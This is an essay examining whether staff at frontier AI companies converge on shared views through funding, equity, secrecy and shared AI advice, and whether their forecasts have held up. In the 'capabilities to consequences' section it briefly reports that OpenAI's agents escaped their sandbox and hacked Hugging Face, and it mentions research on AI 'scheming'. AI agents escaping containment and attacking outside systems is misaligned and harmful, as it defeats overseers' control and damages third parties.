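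The paper's venue is also a reason for some caution, because critics of AI companies can select like-minded colleagues too. The paper appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics. The issue's editors, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), contend that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish.

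A few donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside the companies. Federal agencies show little interest in funding alignment research, so nonprofits mostly turn to donors close to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Donors in the same circle also pay for training programmes such as MATS, where applications have grown about twentyfold in three years.

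A young researcher who knows where grants come from may choose a topic that the donors like. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sees this kind of influence in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a model do. He called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, joked in a 2024 paper that there is free pizza, students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

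Money cannot fully explain the community's beliefs. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave large sums to the field, then dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and her colleagues found that the community remained strong afterwards. Google DeepMind has cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which shows that a fashionable topic can lose support even at a company that had invested in it.

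Transformer says it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, co-workers or lovers in their own office or at a frontier developer. Funders and researchers share a handful of buildings in a handful of cities, two of which, San Francisco and Berkeley, are 13 miles apart. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came from the companies it evaluates. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

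Ties like these make it awkward to criticise people, though Transformer's sources generally thought that those involved handled the conflicts in good faith. Such ties, including marriages, also exist in academia. Separation between research fields is easier to measure. Researchers who analysed the links among more than 6,000 papers found that people in AI safety and people in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, are connected mostly within their own field, with only fragile links between the two.

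Members of the community can reply to the charge of groupthink that few groups argue so much. Transformer grants that LessWrong, a forum for rationalists, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, host detailed, good-faith discussions that move much faster than academic journals. The community also publishes criticism of itself. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, complained on LessWrong that safety researchers outside universities gave poor excuses, such as "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," for not submitting their work to ordinary machine-learning venues.

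The reply is somewhat persuasive. The safety leaders who answered the summit survey in February 2026 gave a very wide range of estimates of the risk, which a group that punished disagreement probably would not have done. But the same leaders largely agreed about when AGI would arrive. People can argue well about how a superintelligence might escape even if none of them doubts that someone will soon build one. Anyone who does doubt it may find the debate pointless and stay away, and the Alignment Forum requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones.

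**Leaving academia.** Universities were partly responsible for researchers leaving. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Universities also lacked the money and computers to train frontier models. Researchers who left gained these resources and could work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in computer science was also flawed, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT.

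Researchers who work in a small circle can lose criticism from people who do not share their assumptions. Transformer quotes a group of scientists who compare research on AI "scheming" to studies of ape language 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. The scientists warn that a small, overlapping set of authors who expect AGI soon may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour in the same way. They still take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments.

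Expecting AGI soon can also make people less willing to submit their work to outside review. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI in two years may feel there is no time to write papers. That is reasonable if the forecast is right, but it also makes people less likely to seek criticism that could correct a wrong forecast.

Transformer's account is based on interviews and one writer's judgement, and it covers safety researchers much more than the engineers who make models larger. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses. A donor that wanted to suppress criticism would presumably not want to fund this article.

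### Shares in the company

Frontier developers pay technical staff partly in equity, and Nolan reports that this can make early employees billionaires. Current and former DeepMind employees said colleagues were leaving partly for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had gone public at the time. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

Companies that pay partly in equity tend to attract people who already believe in them, even before owning shares can affect what those people think. Suppose an engineer has to choose between $500,000 a year in cash and $300,000 in cash plus shares now priced at $200,000. The offer with shares is worth $900,000 to someone who expects the share price to triple but $400,000 to someone who expects it to halve, so the optimist takes the shares and the sceptic takes the cash.

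After that, employees have a financial reason to keep believing that their company should build AI, even if they think it is dangerous. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before anyone worse does. An employee with valuable shares can be sincerely frightened of AI and still welcome that argument, because it justifies staying in the job. Stopping development altogether would cost them a great deal of money. But shareholders also have a reason to prevent any disaster that would ruin the company, so equity does not reward every kind of carelessness.

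It is plausible that owning equity makes employees more likely to believe in near-term AGI, but the evidence is indirect. People can hold that belief without equity, since some, such as Khoriaty, have taken large pay cuts because they hold it. Comparing employees' forecasts before and after they sell their shares would be more informative, although those who sell first may have already lost confidence.

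### Results that stay inside

An employee who wants a second opinion on an alarming or exciting result may not be allowed to ask anyone outside the company for one. Starting around 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned their research into products, they tightened the rules on what staff could publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI and a stricter internal review.

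A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's papers. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about whether it was right. The employee said this influences which projects people take on, since nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not release. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would become faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous reports from former staff, but DeepMind's embargo at least shows that such restrictions exist.

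Secrecy could make views more alike in two ways. Staff hear criticism mainly from colleagues, who have seen the same results and work towards the same goals. And when outsiders object, insiders can easily dismiss them, because the outsiders are often discussing older models. Insiders will sometimes be right to do so, but over time they may come to treat disagreement as a sign that the other person hasn't seen the data.

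Staff who change jobs spread views between companies, even though secrecy about results should make developers' views diverge. They may not take documents with them, but they do take their sense of which methods are promising and which failed. Failures are the results most likely to go unpublished, so outsiders may see mostly successes, while each company knows only about its own failures. Even inside a company, only a small group may have full access. Transformer reports that access to the best models varies among employees, and that some say they have little more than academics do.

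### Asking the same models

People who ask the same AI for advice might also end up with the same opinions. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes "invisible groupthink", in which members of a team ask the same AI the same question at around the same time, get similar answers, and mistake this for independent agreement. The usual warning signs, such as a boss pressing a view or doubters keeping quiet, are missing. The post credits the phrase to a 2026 paper that it does not name. It describes teams in general and offers no evidence about AI companies.

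A University of Washington team gave open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and found that different models often produced similar answers (Allen School, 2026). The school's blog post also reports a comparison of more than 350 models. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the strongest models were the most likely to make the same errors. If models are this similar, developers' views may not stay much more varied because people at Anthropic consult Claude while people at OpenAI consult GPT.

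The effects on people are more mixed. Earlier studies reviewed in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but less varied as a group, and that people who brainstormed with a language model had less diverse ideas. But the blog post mentions a 2024 study in which people who saw AI suggestions produced more varied ideas than those who did not. It attributes this to people arguing with the suggestions instead of simply accepting them.

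AI can also change how teammates talk to each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI affected the words teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how they understood the task. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents joined groups of people who had to settle on a common description. When there were many agents, people converged on wording they agreed with less. They resisted phrases they thought an AI had written, but less so as they spent more time with the agents. A weaker model had much less influence because it did not stick to its own wording from round to round.

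Agreeing on a description is very different from deciding whether a model is safe to release. *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap* offers the closest business evidence. It discusses hotels, grocers and landlords whose separate AI systems arrived at matching prices or promotions without the firms agreeing to it. At an AI company, the danger of staff converging on the same view is probably greatest when they ask a model something they cannot check, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

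Today's AI models may help to preserve the industry's shared views, because their developers choose much of what they learn and train them in how to answer. An employee who asks the company's own model about the future of AI could get an answer that reflects a colleague's opinion. The shared views cannot have originated in AI advice, because Amodei's group already believed in scaling when it left OpenAI, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

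## Do developers agree because the evidence points that way?

Staff at frontier developers may agree about fast progress because of selective hiring, shared funders and long hours in one office, but a belief picked up from colleagues can still be true. Their defenders explain the agreement more simply, saying that the staff saw the evidence before anyone else and read it correctly.

### The insiders' case

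Staff at a frontier developer use its models before the public does. They also see how much each increase in computing power improves a model, including in unpublished experiments. On this account, believers in scaling expected rapid progress in 2020 because they had watched models improve steadily with size, while most outsiders had not looked. Progress then came roughly as they had expected. A group's success with a prediction that others found absurd is a reason to take its next prediction more seriously.

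Daniel Kokotajlo is the most often cited example. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blogger had helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, the new scenario that the post introduced, so he was a sympathetic judge. But the forecast also impressed OpenAI, which hired Kokotajlo in 2022.

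Kokotajlo made his forecast before he worked at OpenAI, so he can't have relied on its private results. That suggests the evidence was available to outsiders, which supports the belief in fast progress but weakens the idea that insiders have special access to the truth. One good forecast is also easy to find afterwards, when people have forgotten the bad ones. A fairer test would use predictions from many people, recorded in advance.

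### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test of this kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It had 169 participants. When the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

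Four of those questions were about AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

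The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so more. If we treat each group as one forecaster, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that greatly exaggerates the evidence, because language models improved faster than people expected and this probably explains all four results.

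The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Domain experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, again because they expected too much progress. People who simply assume that technology will advance quickly would have produced the same pattern. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that continued the existing trend.

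The tournament shows that the doubters of 2022 were wrong about AI, but it did not compare frontier developers' staff with everyone else. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that forecasters had predicted more progress for 2025 than occurred. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, so their forecasts could be too high by a wider margin.

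Developers may also have overestimated AI progress in one case, and they underestimated it in another. Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify this by mid-2027, and complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear how likely it thought the prediction was. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not expect the methods Claude was using on that problem to lead to a proof, but one of its own mathematicians released a proof three months later.

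### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's charge that developers are a herd depends partly on whether they have followed one another in the wrong direction. His claims are specific enough to check. In a March 2025 interview, published as Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), he said that LLMs could retrieve existing solutions but could not find new solutions to new problems. He also said that nobody knew how to build agents except by having them repeat plans from their training, and that there was "absolutely no way" that scaling up LLMs would produce human-level AI within two years.

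LeCun was wrong about new solutions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, and through that how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have retrieved this solution, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that OpenAI's models had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about how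 fluids flow, in September.

Later evidence also counts against his remark about agents. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for a program that could only repeat old plans.

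LeCun can defend the part of his position that distinguishes solving a problem from asking the right question. People had been asking about the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose a promising approach before Claude went beyond the mathematics that Alpöge had mastered. So these proofs do not test whether an AI can identify questions worth asking.

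He also allowed in 2025 that an LLM might be one component of a more inventive system. Today's models get much of their ability from further training on problems with checkable answers, and they use tools and try many approaches. If that means they are no longer really LLMs, the claim could still be true, but it would no longer be a criticism of the supposed herd, which went on to build these systems.

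By October 2026 LeCun had narrowed the claim. In a Seoul speech reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as involving predictable sequences, but said that most of the real world is much harder to predict. When Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied in a post quoted by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that we still have no level-5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driverless taxis carry passengers, but only in certain areas, and no robot learns as quickly as a child.

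We don't yet know whether LLMs can lead to that kind of competence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling them a dead end in July. His alternative, "world models" that learn to predict physical events, may be necessary for robots. His two-year deadline for human-level AI runs out in March 2027. But an approach that proved the Riemann hypothesis is not a dead end in any ordinary sense. If the companies copied one another, they copied something that worked, though we cannot know what they would have found if more of them had tried something else.

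### Do the forecasts move both ways?

People who reason from evidence should sometimes find that it points in a direction they did not expect, and should say so. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, publishes its old forecasts, which makes this easy to check. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the years by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

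| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Both men moved their dates back during 2025, Kokotajlo because progress was slower than in his scenario, and Lifland partly because he had corrected errors in the group's model. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many people had pushed their dates back that year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

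The group then moved its AGI forecasts earlier again, by about a year and a half in April 2026, mainly because programming agents had improved faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened them slightly in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened them sharply in November. The November forecasters all now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a developer will have AI researchers it would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

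This record is much better than that of a group that explains away every failed prediction, but it has some worrying features. Forecasters who give each new piece of evidence its full weight should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Lifland shortened his forecast five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. AI may simply have surprised him five times, but he may also have reacted too little each time. And in August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% to the acceleration that the group judged had arrived by November.

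Not all the revisions were responses to data. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were selected for believing in them. By mid-2024 he had moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, and he now thinks this was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. If those people knew something he didn't, he was right to listen. But an observer could not distinguish learning from them from the drift psychologists find in groups of like-minded people, and perhaps Lifland can't either.

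Kokotajlo's median forecast fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI and didn't change until some months after he left. Here too, he may have learned something inside the company, or his colleagues may have influenced him.

The group says it gives only a little weight to the predictions of researchers at AI companies. It reasons, sensibly, that if nobody at the companies expected automated programming by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the predictions of those who do expect it must count for something. But the November revision depended most on an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, made by METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the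 test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It thought that computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence, as 凤凰网 points out in an article on the forecast.

METR does not work for Anthropic, so its estimate is a far better check than a company's own announcement. But if several outside forecasters shorten their timelines because of that estimate, their agreement will add little evidence beyond the estimate itself.

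### Hinton and Bengio

The views of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are harder to dismiss as products of the Bay Area. Hinton spent most of his career in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal. Both were famous for their work on neural networks long before they began speaking publicly about extinction in 2023, and neither came up through effective altruism or the rationalist community. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

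The two men are only partly independent of the companies' staff. Hinton worked part-time for Google for a decade and left in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, had been his student. The main arguments about losing control of AI had been in print for years by then, so neither man can have come to the subject entirely fresh. But Hinton gave a reason from his own field, that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then pool it almost instantly, which human brains cannot do.

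LeCun is a useful comparison because he belongs to the same network as Hinton and Bengio. He worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, and alongside Bengio at Bell Labs. If contact with the same people determined what someone thinks about AI risk, LeCun should agree with them. His disagreement suggests that Hinton and Bengio made up their own minds, though three people are too few to show much. Their agreement with worried staff at Anthropic is stronger evidence that the worry is justified than agreement from two more Anthropic employees would be, because colleagues are more likely to make the same mistakes. It is weaker evidence than agreement from two people who had never met anyone involved.

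### When nearly everyone misjudged the tools

People can use a technology and still misjudge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for METR in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each one.

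Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes, took about 119, and afterwards believed they had taken 80.

Outside experts did even worse. Specialists in machine learning, some of them from frontier developers, predicted a 38% reduction, and academic economists, who don't work in the same offices or read the same forums, predicted 39%. Earlier studies had found that AI sped programmers up, often on simple, artificial tasks, and models were scoring well on benchmarks. Both groups probably made the same mistake because they had seen the same misleading evidence, not because of groupthink.

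The result is from early 2025 and is too old to describe the tools of late 2026. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original participants returned and took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much AI had helped.

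People's impressions of their own productivity are still doubtful evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when that trial was finding a slowdown. Both results can be true, since the survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed, but the trial is a reason to be suspicious of the estimates.

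Counts of developers' output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can produce longer code that does the same job. Developers therefore still have to be careful about trusting their impressions of how much AI is speeding up their research, even if they are right that the effect is now large.

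### From capabilities to consequences

People who expected fast progress have been more right than their critics about what AI would be able to do, but that doesn't mean we should also trust them about what will happen next. The best evidence for this caution comes from the forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others. Short-term questions about benchmarks and hydrogen prices may require different skills from long-term ones, and more questions will resolve in 2030.

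Capabilities matter to the argument about danger, because an AI that can't do much can't kill everyone. At Sciences Po in September 2026, LeCun gave the limits of LLMs as a reason not to fear them, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That reason is weaker now than when he first offered it. But putting the chance of extinction from a very capable AI at 10% also requires assumptions about what the AI will want, whether people will notice in time, and whether they will be able to stop it, and an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost no evidence about any of these.

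Social effects depend even more on people outside the companies. Murray expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay any complete transformation of society. A developer could correctly predict when AI will be able to do an accountant's job but be wrong by a decade about when accountants will lose their jobs, because that also depends on clients, regulators and the accountants themselves.

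Misplaced trust in developers could do the most harm when it concerns safeguards. The people who foresaw that models would become powerful are mostly experts in training them, and keeping a powerful model inside a sandbox takes different expertise. LeCun told Forlini that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism the same week. OpenAI had been right for years about how capable its agents would become, but it still failed to stop them from escaping and hacking Hugging Face.

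## What happens to staff who disagree?

If AI companies suffered from groupthink in Janis's sense, employees with doubts would keep quiet, colleagues would pressure anyone who spoke up, and the staff would look unanimous from outside. Outsiders can look for these symptoms because many employees have signed letters, resigned or lost their jobs since 2023 after disagreeing with their employers. There is some evidence of all three symptoms at OpenAI, and less at Anthropic.

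### The letter for Sam Altman

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, the directors said they removed him because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. An Atlantic article, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, later reported that the directors had found Altman less than forthcoming on several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had told three other directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

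By the end of the Monday after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within five days of the firing.

The 97% of OpenAI staff who signed the letter demanding the board's resignation and Altman's return may have had good reasons to sign. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* pointed to the goodwill Altman had earned and to anger at directors who would not explain themselves. Employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was reportedly preparing a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

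Peer pressure may have added signatures too. More than 500 people had signed when Maginative first reported the letter, and more than 650 had signed by 11:45 that morning. Threatening to resign is risky alone, but there was very little risk in joining hundreds of others, especially as Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Refusing also gets harder as the list grows, and by Monday night colleagues could probably work out who the 23 holdouts were.

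A secret ballot would have helped separate these explanations. People who were loyal to Altman, angry with the board or worried about their shares would have voted the same way in private, while those who signed to fit in might not have.

Signing the letter revealed little about a person's views on safety, as Sutskever's case shows. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* notes that he had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal, and he may have meant that, but he left OpenAI the following May amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. The letter was about who should run the company, so someone could sign it because the board had handled the firing badly and still think Altman was moving too fast.

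### Shares in exchange for silence

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many made up most of their pay. The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, refused to sign and told the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox. Altman said that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company dropped the terms.

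This pressure on dissenters came from a contract rather than from disapproving colleagues, and it applied to departing staff. It also means that if few former employees criticised OpenAI between 2019 and 2024, their silence is poor evidence that they left satisfied.

Piper's story came out the day after Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that safety had lost out to products. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders before leaving, according to Fortune (2025), so he had not censored himself inside the company, but he seems to have lost the argument.

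Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI were still there by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up", but admitted that he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial.

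Kokotajlo warned those who remained about groupthink. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on their incentives, so it is unsurprising for staff to conclude that humanity will be better off if their company wins the race to AGI. This can happen without anyone being silenced. It is closer to what McCauley called internalization than to compliance, and an anonymous survey would not detect it because staff would be reporting what they actually believe.

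In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Spokesman-Review reports that they argued AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. They also asked for a culture in which staff could criticise their employers. Some withheld their names because they feared repercussions, according to *Ex-OpenAI staff call for “right to warn” about AI risks without retaliation*. That is fairly direct evidence of fear, at least among the people who signed. Pacing the Frontier is weaker evidence about whether staff fear repercussions, because several of the signatories' bosses signed it too.

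### The group chat goes public

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon also said many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but admit to fear in private.

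The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. An example would be an executive who privately worries about extinction but tells a reporter that the risks are manageable. An employee who says nothing is self-censoring, a milder form of the same problem. In both cases outsiders will underestimate how many people are worried.

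One public statement can then prompt many others. Suppose ten worried researchers would each speak publicly once enough others had. The first needs nobody else to have spoken, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, which prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second researcher needed two others instead of one, the first would speak, nobody would follow, and the public would see a lone eccentric. The two groups are equally worried and almost equally willing to speak, but the public would conclude that everyone in the first group is worried and almost nobody in the second is. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this threshold effect in 1978, and Kuran used a similar model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

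After Coxon resigned, others at AI companies may have felt freer to voice their fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In the same post, quoted by Nautilus, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, told the Times that the change was "a bit of a dam break" and that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme.

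But people can also join in because a claim has become popular. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, discusses what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's posts got over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar complaint in 2024, but the larger audience doesn't make Coxon more credible than Leike.

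The group-chat messages suggest that Anthropic's staff were revealing beliefs they already held. But they wrote those messages after Coxon's posts, and people easily persuade themselves that they always agreed. The comments on Pacing the Frontier are better evidence, because some employees had expressed the same fears there six weeks earlier, under their own names, though to a smaller audience than in September.

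Leahy's account also differs from Janis's account of groupthink, in which members hide their doubts from one another. These employees had discussed their doubts in chats, at dinners and in office channels, and feared the reaction of outsiders. Pluralistic ignorance therefore poorly describes the Anthropic staff in that group chat, who knew that others shared their doubts.

Coxon rejected Anthropic's decision to keep racing, not its leaders' beliefs. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei called for slower development while Anthropic went on building. The freedom of Coxon's colleagues to discuss extinction is therefore weak evidence of how freely they could challenge the decision to keep racing.

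Preference falsification could now also affect staff who think the risk is low. An Anthropic researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% might have found it awkward to say so in September. There is no good evidence of how many such people exist, and public posts would not reveal those who keep quiet.

### Did Coxon prove anything?

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had offered "no proof". Coxon did not publish emails, name a dangerous project, or describe an occasion when executives ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had not revealed any non-public information about either company.

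The complaint that Coxon gave no examples is fair when applied to his most serious charge, that neither company acts responsibly, because readers cannot check that charge without them. The complaint is weaker against his claim that the people building AI fear it, because several colleagues confirmed this. According to Forlini, Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares even though the company was preparing to go public. That is a good reason to think he is sincere, although he could still be wrong about the risk.

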